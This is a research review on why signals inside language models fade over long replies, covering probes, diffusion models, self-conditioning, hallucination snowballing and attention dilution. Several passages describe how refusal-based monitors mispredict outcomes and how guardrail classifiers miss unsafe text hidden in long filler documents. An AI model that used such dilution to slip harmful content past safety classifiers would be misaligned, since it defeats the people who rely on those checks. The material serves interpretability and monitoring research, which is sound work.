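### Answers that have to be worked out

A model can refuse in a few words, but it may not have computed the answer to an arithmetic problem until it has worked through the steps. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) had two Qwen 2.5 models write out solutions to 200 grade-school mathematics problems, then cut off their reasoning after each step and asked for the final answer.

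| Model | Question only | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 49% |

Of the problems each model eventually got right, the smaller model already had the correct answer after the first step in 3.5 percent, and the larger model in 4.1 percent. When Garcia supplied a correct solution one step at a time, the smaller model's accuracy rose gradually, from 5 percent after the first step to 99 percent after the last.

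Stopping early and resampling measure different things, though. Imagine a model that always solves a certain problem correctly, but only after five written steps. Every continuation from the prompt ends with the same answer, so resampling would place commitment at position zero. Yet if we stopped the model after the first step, it couldn't give the answer, even though the outcome was already predictable. A probe that predicts correctness at position zero may also only be detecting how hard the question is. Commitment to a particular answer can't explain an early peak in that signal.

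An answer already in the text can strongly influence the model's final answer. Garcia gave models correct reasoning that ended with a wrong answer line, then asked for the answer. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer on 59 of 100 problems, and Qwen 2.5-32B on 1. Larger models may therefore depend less on the written answer, since they can recompute it from the steps. This matters for the commitment explanation because most of the evidence for it comes from models with 20 billion parameters or fewer.

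### Models that do not write from left to right

In an ordinary language model, the first words of a reply are also the first to be produced, so it is hard to tell whether position or time matters more. Diffusion language models separate the two. They start with a reply made entirely of masked tokens and fill it in over many denoising steps. At each step, the model predicts all the missing tokens and keeps some of these predictions, which can be anywhere in the reply.

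Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether correctness becomes easier to read during denoising. They trained probes on two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, at seven of 128 denoising steps. For grade-school mathematics, AUROC rose from about 0.67–0.71 at the first step to 0.78–0.82 at the last. Gains were similar for science questions and code, at about 0.08 to 0.11. For producing data in a required JSON format, AUROC started at about 0.8 and rose by only about 0.04.

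The signal at the first step seems to reflect how hard the task is. A probe on the last prompt token of Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary model, did about as well on most tasks. Chiu and Liu also started five random runs for each JSON task and finished only the one the probe rated highest after an early step. This didn't improve the results at all, so the probe could separate hard tasks from easy ones but couldn't pick out the better runs of the same task.

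Chiu and Liu describe the later gain as unique to diffusion models, but they didn't test a probe throughout an ordinary model's reply. In several experiments described earlier, correctness also became easier to read as an ordinary model wrote. By the last diffusion step, the probe is reading a finished answer. The signal may accumulate because more of the answer is available, regardless of the order in which the model writes it.

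For refusals, by contrast, *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that predictions of "sorry" and "can't" were concentrated in the first 8 percent of denoising steps in the same two families of models. Because these predictions were also concentrated near the beginning of the reply, the researchers tested the effect of position by inserting text at different points before denoising began. With no insertion, the base version of LLaDA gave unsafe replies to 86 percent of harmful prompts. Inserting a refusal sentence at the start of the reply reduced this to 8 percent, and inserting it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 42 percent. Text fixed early in denoising can therefore steer a reply even when it isn't at the beginning, although text at the beginning has more influence.

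Wang and colleagues also fixed a refusal word in place at different steps, whenever the model was already predicting one. In the base models, doing this in the first few steps made replies safer, but the benefit faded after step 8. This resembles commitment, since a late refusal word has to fit into a reply that is already largely written. But part of the decline may have occurred because later interventions affected fewer runs, as the researchers left a run unchanged if the model was no longer predicting a refusal word at the chosen step.

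In the safety-trained version of LLaDA, a refusal word was the top prediction at some point in 98 percent of the runs that ended in unsafe replies, but the model fixed one in place in only 4 percent of them. This refusal signal lasted an average of 7 steps in unsafe runs and 21 in safe ones. In the unsafe runs, it faded because the model was settling on compliance, so a monitor that treated the early signal as a final decision would have wrongly predicted a refusal.

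## Does it fade because the model conditions on its own output?

Uncertainty may fade because the model conditions on its own words. Once it has written a wrong date, for example, it generates the rest of its reply from text that includes that date. Later sentences may fit the date well, so the model can predict them confidently even if the date was a guess.

### Exposure bias and self-conditioning

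Language models first learn from text written by people. During this training, the model predicts each token from the real preceding text, even where it would have written something else, a method called teacher forcing. When the model generates a reply, it continues its own text, which may contain mistakes it rarely saw in training. This mismatch between training and generation is called exposure bias. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) argue that it causes errors to build up, because an odd token makes the text less familiar to the model and further odd tokens more likely.

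They measure the build-up as

excess accumulated error = (R(l) − l·ε(l)) / (l·ε(l))

We compute the accumulated regret R(l) by letting the model write l tokens and summing, over those tokens, the KL divergence between a reference model's next-token probabilities and the model's own. We compute ε(l) the same way on text from the reference model, but average over the tokens instead of summing. The baseline l·ε(l) is the regret we would expect if the model's own text caused no extra errors. For a 100-token reply with ε = 0.5, the baseline is 50. If R is 60, the excess is (60 − 50)/50, or 20 percent.

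Arora and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a copy fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The excess was 61 percent when GPT-2 always picked its most likely token, which also produced loops of repeated sentences. It was 39 percent when GPT-2 sampled from its unmodified probabilities. Changing only how tokens were chosen therefore removed more than a third of the excess. An earlier study by He and colleagues found that language models can recover from flawed text, and the two groups disagree about how much exposure bias matters.

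Self-conditioning is the effect of a model's own earlier tokens on its later ones. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game to show that it would occur even without a training mismatch. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, and a model learns from records of these games. The model then has to play without knowing where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. In the records, opening box 1 always led to the prize, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

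This model has learned its training data perfectly and opens box 1 as often as the expert did, so nothing in the text is unfamiliar to it. It goes wrong because it treats its own guess as evidence of where the prize is, an inference that would be valid if the expert had chosen the box. Excess accumulated error can't detect this problem. If the reference is the process that produced the records, the model matches it exactly, and both the regret and the baseline are zero.

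Something similar could happen with facts. People who write down a date of birth usually know it or have looked it up. A model that guesses one may then continue as if the writer had known it.

A model computes the same hidden states, apart from rounding, whether it generated the preceding tokens itself or a researcher pasted them in using the same format. The content and framing of the text do matter. Lampinen and colleagues found that their factuality probe reversed during role-play conversations but changed much less when the context was a science-fiction story clearly presented as a story.

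### Defending a wrong first word

The best-known example of self-conditioning is in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). Zhang, Press and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes/no questions that are hard to answer without intermediate steps, such as whether a number is prime or whether a chain of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 began its answer with "Yes" or "No" 95.67 percent of the time, and ChatGPT 98.40 percent. On average, GPT-4 answered 17 percent of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 40 percent.

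After giving a wrong answer, the models supported it with a false claim. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked separately, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. When asked about their own false claims in a new conversation, GPT-4 rejected 87 percent of them and ChatGPT rejected 67 percent.

These follow-up questions were all about false claims, so a model that tended to say "no" would also do well. That tendency can't explain the results on flights, or on a third set of questions about US senators, because there the original mistake was to say "yes".

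Prompting for step-by-step reasoning first eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced them to at most 10 percent for primes and 30 percent for flights. Many of the original mistakes therefore came from having to choose the first word before working out the answer. About 95 percent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained claims that it rejected when asked about them separately.

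These models are now old, and reasoning models no longer have to start with a verdict. The experiment also doesn't show what the hidden states contained while the models were writing the false claims. When asked, GPT-4 could work out that 13 is not a factor, but it may not have computed this while defending its answer.

### Planting errors in the history

A long reply differs from a short one in both its length and the mistakes it contains. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of the two with a simple task. The prompt lists words and a number for each. In every turn, the user names a word and the model adds its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added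 the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong.

With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the share of planted errors rose, which is evidence of self-conditioning. Larger models lost less accuracy with length, and those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. This is some of the limited evidence in this area from models well above 32 billion parameters, though it concerns accuracy rather than readability.

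The size of the effect probably depends on the task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a written counter that went up by one each turn stayed correct where the running total had failed. The paper attributes the difference to the lookup and two-digit addition that the running total requires.

### Confidence after a false claim

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a paper from July, followed a model's confidence token by token after its first false claim. He compared each model M with a stronger reference model O that read the same text. For a possible next token x, their disagreement is

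δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

If we draw x many times from M's own probabilities, the average of δ² splits into two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The average of δ is the KL divergence of M from O. Chakrabarti calls the first part squared bias and the second part risk.

Suppose M gives two names a probability of 0.5 each, and O gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then δ is −0.59 for the first name and 1.61 for the second. The average is 0.51, so the squared bias is 0.26, and the variance is 1.21. M's entropy is 0.69. If O had also given each name 0.5, the bias and variance would both be zero, but M's entropy would still be 0.69. Entropy therefore doesn't measure how much the two models disagree.

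Chakrabarti had four Qwen3 models write long factual answers, and a Claude model with web search checked each claim. Qwen3-14B was the reference. At the first token of the first unsupported claim, the entropy, the average disagreement and its spread (the square root of the variance) all jumped. The table shows how many tokens each quantity took to fall halfway from its peak to the level where it settled. The last two columns compare that level with the one just before the claim.

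| Model | Half-life of entropy | Half-life of average disagreement | Half-life of spread | Final entropy compared with before | Final spread compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | +45% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.1 | +38% | +6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 | +26% | +5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | +11% | +9% |

The model's entropy halves within one token, while the disagreement takes about three to five. So for a few tokens, the model is confident about its next word even though the reference would often choose a different one. This fits Snel and Oh's earlier finding that entropy flags the first token of a false span but little after it.

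But the disagreement is brief. The spread ends up close to its original level in all four models, closer in relative terms than the entropy does. The two signals differ mainly in how quickly they fall, and that difference is only a few tokens, so it can't explain a decline that lasts hundreds of tokens.

The half-lives also depend on the reference model. When Chakrabarti used DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model from another family, the half-lives of the average disagreement and its spread shortened to about 1.7 and 1.5 tokens. Entropy still fell fastest, with a half-life of 0.4 tokens, but by a smaller margin. Part of the shortening may come from noise, because the two families divide text into different tokens and he had to match them up.

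### Later false claims in a run

In replies by Qwen3-8B that mixed true and false claims, a claim was more likely to be false if the one before it was false (50 percent) than if it was true (29 percent). Some of this difference may arise because parts of a reply cover harder material, such as an obscure period in someone's life.

Chakrabarti describes the problem as worse in larger models because the ratio between these two rates rises from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in Qwen3-8B. But the difference between the rates is about 20 percentage points in each of the three larger models, where the ratio rises because the rate after true claims falls. The paper's title could mislead in a similar way. On one set of questions, the share of false claims rose during a reply from roughly 63 to 72 percent in Qwen3-0.6B and from 11 to 28 percent in Qwen3-32B. The relative increase is much greater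 in the larger model, but a smaller share of its claims is false throughout.

He also tested semantic entropy. Like the sampling method in Gabriel and Wang's comparison, it checks whether many answers to the same prompt agree in meaning, and a claim with a high score is more likely to be made up. The score was 28 to 34 percent lower on later false claims in a run than on the first, although the later ones were almost four times as common.

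The signal may fade because the model conditions on its own output, but it may also fade because of how semantic entropy is measured. The 25 comparison answers all start from the original prompt, and a small language model labels each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. Later claims in a run may elaborate on an invented detail that the comparison answers never mention. If one answer supports a claim and the other 24 do neither, the semantic entropy is 0.17, which is also the average for later false claims in Qwen3-8B. The detector may miss these claims because the comparison answers are about something else, rather than because the model has become more confident. Generating the comparison answers from the text just before each claim would show which explanation is right.

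### Reducing the disagreement

To test whether the variance causes further false claims, Chakrabarti ran a reference model alongside six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. When a model gave unusually little probability to the reference's preferred token, he adjusted the model's probabilities over a two-token window to reduce the variance of the disagreement while keeping its average fixed, then let the model continue. With the best setting for each model, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the reply fell by 35 to 74 percent. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 22 to 9 percent.

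Increasing the variance had little effect or made things worse in the Qwen and OLMo models, so the benefit did not come from disturbing the reply alone. But Chakrabarti picked the best setting after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate an effect, and he had only about 20 replies for each of those four models. The reference's knowledge also affects the reply, because the reference determines when to intervene and which tokens become less likely. Keeping the average disagreement fixed limits this influence but does not remove it. The method needs a stronger model at every step, so Chakrabarti presents the result as an upper limit, not a practical way to generate text.

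In another version, he adjusted only the tokens between two consecutive false claims, which prevented the second false claim in 21 to 60 percent of cases. This is weaker evidence because the comparison group included only cases where the second claim was false, so any change that made the model write a different claim would sometimes produce a true one. In Qwen3-8B, about half the claims after a false one were true even without the adjustment, and the adjustment prevented only 33 to 39 percent of the second false claims.

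### What this explains about readability

Self-conditioning explains well why output uncertainty fades after a false claim begins, just as it does after the first token of a short answer. But it does not yet explain why a probe on hidden states gets worse, because Chakrabarti measured only output probabilities. He argues that the variance is invisible to the model because it depends on what the reference predicts, but his algebra shows only that the formula for the variance includes the reference's probabilities. A hidden state contains far more information than the next-token distribution, so it could still indicate that a claim was a guess. Probes can partly predict whether a claim is true, even though that also depends on something outside the model.

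We could test this by training a new probe at each token after a false claim begins and comparing its accuracy with the entropy of the model's output. If both fell within one token, self-conditioning would be a plausible cause of both. If entropy fell but the probe stayed accurate, the model's uncertainty would still be readable even though its output had become confident.

The test would need true claims for comparison, matched for length and type, as with Snel and Oh's results. Self-conditioning on errors also can't fully explain why signals fade, since the sentiment of a film review became harder to read even though it involved no false claim.

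### Do errors compound?

If self-conditioning makes each mistake more likely to cause another, long replies might seem certain to fail. A common argument for this conclusion leaves out self-conditioning and assumes that each token has the same independent chance e of being wrong. A reply of n tokens is then entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1 percent, that probability is about 37 percent for 100 tokens and almost zero for 1,000.

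Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that tokens are not equally important. Most continue a phrase or follow from grammar, while a few key tokens introduce a fact or a logical step. They propose

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower rate for the rest. They also argue that errors are not independent. A wrong key token leads to a fluent continuation that fits the mistake, so errors cluster.

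The chance of a correct reply can still decay exponentially with length when tokens have two different error rates. Suppose 9 of every 100 tokens are key tokens with an error rate of 5 percent, and the other tokens are always right. A 100-token reply is then correct 63 percent of the time, but a 1,000-token reply only 1 percent. The decay slows only if key tokens become rarer as the text gets longer. If their number grew with the square root of the length, the 1,000-token reply would have about 28 key tokens and be correct 24 percent of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Their main measurement, that about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, is a single proportion, so it doesn't establish this. They acknowledge that they haven't fitted the model to data.

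Direct measurements suggest that errors often spread very little. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5 percent in 100-word biographies to 90.5 percent in 500-word ones. But the correlation between errors in consecutive facts was only about 0.1, and close to zero for facts further apart.

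Zhao and colleagues also changed a fact in the first sentence, such as a date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue the biography. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point in the second sentence and rose slightly in the rest. The length of the preceding text made little difference either. Accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher when GPT-4o wrote 200 words on each of two topics than when it wrote 400 words on one. They conclude that errors increase mainly because the model uses up the facts it can state reliably.

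These results seem to contradict the snowballing experiment, but the tasks differ in how much the later text depends on the mistake. A wrong date of birth hardly affects an account of someone's film career, but a model that wrongly says a number is not prime needs a false factor to justify its answer. Chakrabarti's models were also smaller and sampled tokens at random, while GPT-4o always chose its most likely token. Self-conditioning is therefore likely to be strongest in explanations, calculations and elaborations of an invented detail.

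A decline in readability over a long reply may therefore partly reflect changing content. If a model states its best-known facts first, its later claims are harder, and a probe's accuracy may change even if the hidden states represent uncertainty in the same way throughout.

### Would training on self-generated text help?

If exposure bias causes the fade, training a model on its own text should weaken the fade, because flawed text would no longer be unfamiliar. To correct self-conditioning in the box game, the training would have to show the model what happened after its own choices. The model would then learn that its guesses win half the time, and its predicted chance of winning would stay at one half after it picked a box. Training it to copy more of the expert's games would not help.

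In language, this kind of training might keep uncertainty about a claim readable for longer, but it shouldn't stop next-token entropy from falling while the model spells out a name.

The closest evidence comes from the running-total task, where Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models had learned to think from reinforcement learning, which rewards success on the task rather than a likely continuation. They also worked out each turn afresh, without seeing their earlier thinking traces, and their new traces did not refer to their previous answers.

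The second reason has some independent support, because removing earlier turns from the history also reduced self-conditioning in models that didn't think. Prompting models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need to compare models before and after reinforcement learning, with the visible history and the use of thinking held constant.

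Evidence from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, is mixed. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu et al., 2026) compared methods for training a 120-million-parameter version of GPT-2. MiniLLM, which trains the small model on its own text, scored 21.3 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with 17.2 for standard distillation on fixed text. The paper's own method, which also used fixed text but trained the small model's intermediate layers to match the larger model's, scored 21.1 and reduced excess accumulated error compared with standard distillation. A model can therefore become less sensitive to its own errors without training on its own text.

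Neither experiment trained probes on hidden states, so neither shows whether training a model on its own replies makes a decision readable for longer. Testing this would require probes at the same positions in two copies of a model, one trained on fixed text and the other on its own replies. The test should give both copies the same replies, so that differences in wording can't explain the result.

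## Does it fade because attention to the prompt is diluted?

When a model starts its reply, it can attend only to the prompt. After 2,000 tokens, it can also attend to its own text, but its attention weights still sum to one. The prompt's share tends to shrink, which may weaken whatever the current hidden state contains about the request. This attention dilution doesn't depend on the model making a decision or a mistake, so it could also affect other information from the prompt, such as the sentiment of a film review.

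### The arithmetic of dilution

Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. At each position, a head gives every visible token j a score sⱼ and converts the scores to weights with the softmax function:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

If all the attention scores are equal, every token gets the same weight, so a prompt of P tokens gets P/(P + t) of the attention after t more tokens. A 100-token prompt gets 50 percent of the attention at t = 100 and 10 percent at t = 900.

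| Prompt length | Share after 1 token | After 5 tokens | After 100 tokens | After 900 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 95.2% | 80.0% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| 100 tokens | 99.0% | 95.2% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 99.9% | 99.5% | 90.9% | 52.6% |

Trained attention heads favour some tokens over others. Suppose every prompt token scores c higher than every later token. The prompt's share is then P·exp(c)/(P·exp(c) + t). With c = 2, the 100-token prompt still gets 45 percent of the attention at t = 900, but only 8 percent at t = 9,000. A fixed advantage therefore delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same result for a single relevant token.

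*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that, in transformers with a finite vocabulary, the attention weight on every token falls below any chosen level if the text is long enough. The rate depends on the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) blames this effect for models' failure to find the right document in very large contexts. We still need measurements to know how much the weights fall within a 500-token reply, because the proof only covers what happens eventually.

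### How fast the prompt's trace shrinks

Xiang provides the most detailed measurements, using the method described earlier, in which two prompts precede the same human-written text. The models were Pythia-160m, 410m and 1b and Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B, all without instruction training. The prompts in a pair differed in one word, in phrasing or in language, or were unrelated sentences. For each prompt, Xiang averaged the hidden states over 16-token windows ending at tokens 16, 32, 64 and so on, up to 1,024 or 2,048. Xiang then took the difference between the two prompts' averages and kept the part that was common to eight continuations.

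That difference fell roughly in proportion to t^(−α). The exponent α was close to 1 in the first layer of most trained models, as pure dilution predicts for large t, and about 0.55 to 0.7 in most later layers. At α = 0.6, about 8 percent of the difference at token 16 remains at token 1,024, compared with less than 2 percent at α = 1.

The spread of hidden states across continuations stayed almost constant in the trained models, so the signal shrank relative to the noise. How much a probe's AUROC falls depends on how strong the signal was at the start. If the gap between two groups at token 16 is four standard deviations along the probe's direction and α = 0.6, the AUROC falls from 0.998 at token 16 to 0.89 at token 64, 0.70 at token 256 and 0.59 at token 1,024. If the initial gap is 40 standard deviations, with the same α, the AUROC at token 1,024 is still 0.99.

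Prompts that differed more left a larger trace at first, but it faded at nearly the same relative rate. In layer 11 of the trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed in one word. In the later layers of trained models, the trace lasted longer when Xiang shuffled the sentences that followed the prompt. This may be because coherent text gives the model more useful recent material to attend to, but Xiang did not test this.

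A study of output probabilities partly supports this. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write poems on 1,089 topics, then recomputed each token's probability after replacing the request for a poem with a request to rate one. According to their fitted curve, the average change in probability fell from about 0.041 at token 10 to 0.020 at token 100. Replacing the request changed the probabilities more than rewording it did. These two effects converged as the poem got longer in three of five models, but not in Gemma 2 9B or Qwen2.5-7B. It is unclear whether the effect of replacing the request would ever vanish, because the confidence interval for the level at which the Llama curve settles runs from 0 to 0.017.

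### A bound that applies only to very long texts

Xiang also proves that the difference has to shrink eventually. The theorem takes its name from the result that a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it. For a model with L layers, it states that

difference after t tokens ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

Here P is the length of the longer prompt, and C depends on the model's weights but not on t or P. Logarithms grow so slowly that the 1/t factor eventually dominates.

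The proof covers standard softmax attention in models that normalise the input to each block of a layer. It requires bounded attention scores, which the architecture guarantees, and assumes that the vectors entering the normalisation steps after the first layer never get too close to zero. Xiang checked this assumption on texts of up to 1,024 tokens. The proof doesn't cover layers with sliding-window attention, which attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Such a layer loses all direct access to the prompt once the reply is longer than the window.

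The bound is uninformative at the lengths Xiang measured, because a trained head can weight one token far more heavily than another. The largest possible ratio is exp(Δ), where Δ is the gap between the head's highest and lowest scores, and the bound becomes informative only when t is much larger than P·exp(Δ). In the first three layers of the trained Pythia-160m, the median Δ was 17 to 18. Since exp(17) is about 24 million, the bound for a 26-token prompt would become informative only when the continuation was far longer than 600 million tokens, while the model can process only 2,048. The measured exponents below 1 therefore neither confirm nor contradict the theorem.

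### Direct and relayed information

A later position can receive information about the prompt directly, by attending to the prompt, or by relay, by attending to a continuation token whose hidden state already contains that information. There is no relay in the first layer, because the continuation tokens are still identical after both prompts. Relay through later layers also produces the logarithms in the bound.

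Xiang separated the two paths and then tried to cancel the dilution by adding

γ · log(n/P)

to the scores of all prompt tokens except the first, where n is the number of tokens visible so far. With γ = 1, this multiplies a prompt token's weight by n/P before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. In the uniform example with P = 100 and t = 900, each prompt token then counts ten times as much, so the prompt's share is about 53 percent instead of 10 percent. In a second version, Xiang chose γ separately for each head. The table shows the results for layer 11 of Pythia-160m.

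| Stage of training | α | α of the direct path | α of the relayed path | α with the same bias for all heads | α with a separate bias for each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| After about 1 billion tokens | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Fully trained | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.25 | −0.01 |

In the untrained model, relayed information hardly decays and makes up 97 percent of the squared difference remaining at the end. Early in training, the relayed part starts to decay too, so the total decays faster. In the fully trained model, the two parts point in partly opposite directions and cancel, so their sum decays faster than either.

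The bias nearly stops the decay in the untrained model and removes most of it after a billion tokens of training. With a separate bias for each head, 58 percent of the difference at token 16 would remain at token 1,024, compared with 6 percent without the bias. In the fully trained model, the per-head bias stops the decay completely, but it raises perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by at least 140 percent. That is so disruptive that the result is poor evidence about how the normal model works. The uniform bias raises perplexity by 16 percent and lowers α from 0.65 to 0.25.

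As a control, Xiang applied the same bias to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation. This lowered α only to 0.53, so general disruption can't explain most of the effect.

Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the decay. The control supports only the narrower claim that extra attention to the prompt preserves its trace. Extra attention could do this even if the trace had faded for another reason, just as repeating an instruction can help someone who ignored it the first time. In a behavioural test, Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French, and a half-strength bias raised the share of replies entirely in French from 31 to 94 percent over 2,048 tokens. But in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, a constant bias of the same average size worked as well as one that grew with the length of the text.

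In ordinary generation, unlike in these experiments, the text can reveal which prompt it followed. Xiang let Pythia-160m and Qwen2.5-0.5B continue prompts freely and trained a classifier on the words in their output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could still identify the prompt's language with over 80 percent accuracy, but not a changed detail, the phrasing or the genre. The test was small, with three scenes. A refusal is probably more like language than like a detail, because the model keeps writing words that fit the refusal.

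### Attention within and between turns

Work on chatbots had already raised the idea that a model loses track of its instructions because its attention to them falls. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation). The copy under test followed its own instructions less and less and began to follow the other copy's.

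Li and colleagues then measured attention to the system prompt in the smaller LLaMA2-7B. It stayed almost constant within each of the model's turns and dropped sharply between turns. They note that this contradicts uniform dilution, which would lower attention to the prompt with every token, whoever wrote it. Their explanation is that the model's own text stays in a narrow region of the space of hidden states, close to the system prompt, while the other speaker's text adds new directions.

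If this were true in general, dilution could not explain a fade within a single reply. But the plotted result comes from one attention head and 12 conversations. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella et al., 2026) reports that attention to the prompt fell during generation in nine models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. Its results are averaged over the heads of the last layer, so the two findings may differ simply because they come from different heads.

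Attention to the measured part of the prompt fell earlier in longer contexts. With a context of 1,446 tokens, it was near zero throughout 60 generation steps, whereas with 192 tokens it was much higher. Attention that starts near zero can't fall much further, so a later drop in readability would need another cause. Marwah and colleagues combine attention with output entropy and the distance of the hidden state from position zero into an index that predicts worse task performance with an AUROC of 0.95. That score is for the whole index, so we can't tell from it how much attention matters.

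### Unsafe text in a long document

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested whether dilution affects the safety judgments of guardrails, which are models that classify a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe. The study placed short passages inside harmless Wikipedia text and repeatedly doubled the total length, from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 guardrail configurations, the share of unsafe passages caught fell from 76 to 25 percent, while accuracy on safe passages changed by only about 1 percentage point on average.

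A longer text might be harder to classify even without dilution. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues filled the same lengths with copies of the unsafe passage, so it still took up the whole text. The share caught fell from 85 to 68 percent, a drop of about 18 points compared with 51 under dilution, so they attribute most of the original loss to dilution. But repeating the evidence many times may offset some of the harm from length, so the control may understate the effect of length.

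A guardrail makes its decision at the last token of the input. In six guardrails, attention from that token to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest texts. Uniform attention to a passage of fixed length would have fallen by a factor of 128. The guardrails were therefore much better than uniform attention at picking out the relevant passage, yet they still missed most unsafe passages at the longest length. When the filler was copies of the passage, attention to unsafe text was higher at 32,768 words than at 256.

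Two interventions support a causal role for the surrounding text. At lengths of 8,192 words and more, hiding everything except the unsafe passage and the formatting tokens raised the share caught from 48 to 70 percent. Keeping an equal amount of random filler instead of the passage lowered it to 24 percent. When Chen and colleagues multiplied attention to the passage by eight in the 5 percent of heads that singled it out most consistently, the share rose by 6 points. The same change in random heads did not help. Attention in those heads therefore matters, but restoring it helps much less than removing the filler.

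The content of the filler mattered too. Wikipedia text on a related topic caused slightly smaller losses than random text of the same length, so token count alone doesn't explain the effect. *LongGuard* also measures classification of a finished document, whereas a model writing a refusal adds text that agrees with its decision. The result is most relevant to thinking traces that discuss things other than the request at length.

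### A large weight can carry little information

All these attention measurements can misstate how much a token contributes to a head's output. A head multiplies a vector from each visible token by that token's attention weight, then adds the results. A token with a large weight contributes little if its vector is short or if other vectors cancel it.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure token j's contribution as

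cⱼ = aⱼ · (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(o, vⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the attention weight, vⱼ is the token's vector, o is the head's total output, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions add up to one. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 in the same direction. The first adds 0.09 to the length of the output and the second adds 0.5, so the token with 90 percent of the attention supplies only about 15 percent of the output.

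Researchers ranked tokens by four measures of importance, removed the highest-ranked ones and checked how much worse four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted text. Raw attention weights were the worst guide to which tokens mattered. They fail most clearly on attention sinks, which are tokens, often including the first in the text, that receive a lot of attention but contribute little. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that sinks in vision-language models received 29 to 77 percent of the attention within an image but accounted for 3 to 16 percent of the size of the output. In Gemma 4, however, tokens with similarly high attention did matter, so we can't ignore every sink.

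This makes the flat attention within a turn harder to interpret. Li, Liu and colleagues measured attention to a system prompt at the start of the text. If the head they plotted used the prompt's first token as a sink, total attention to the prompt could stay constant while attention to its instructions fell. Attention to the prompt could also fall without much loss of information if the tokens that lost attention contributed nothing. In Xiang's experiments, attention to the prompt predicted the decay of its trace only for a brief period early in training. Before that period, attention did not reflect the relayed information, and afterwards sinks dominated the weights.

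### A prompt difference is not a decision

The hidden-state difference avoids the problem with attention weights, but it doesn't measure a decision either. One pair of prompts in Xiang's hand-written set differs only in whether it was raining or snowing in Paris. As with the sentiment of a film review, the models didn't need to keep this information, but a chat model needs its refusal decision to write the reply.

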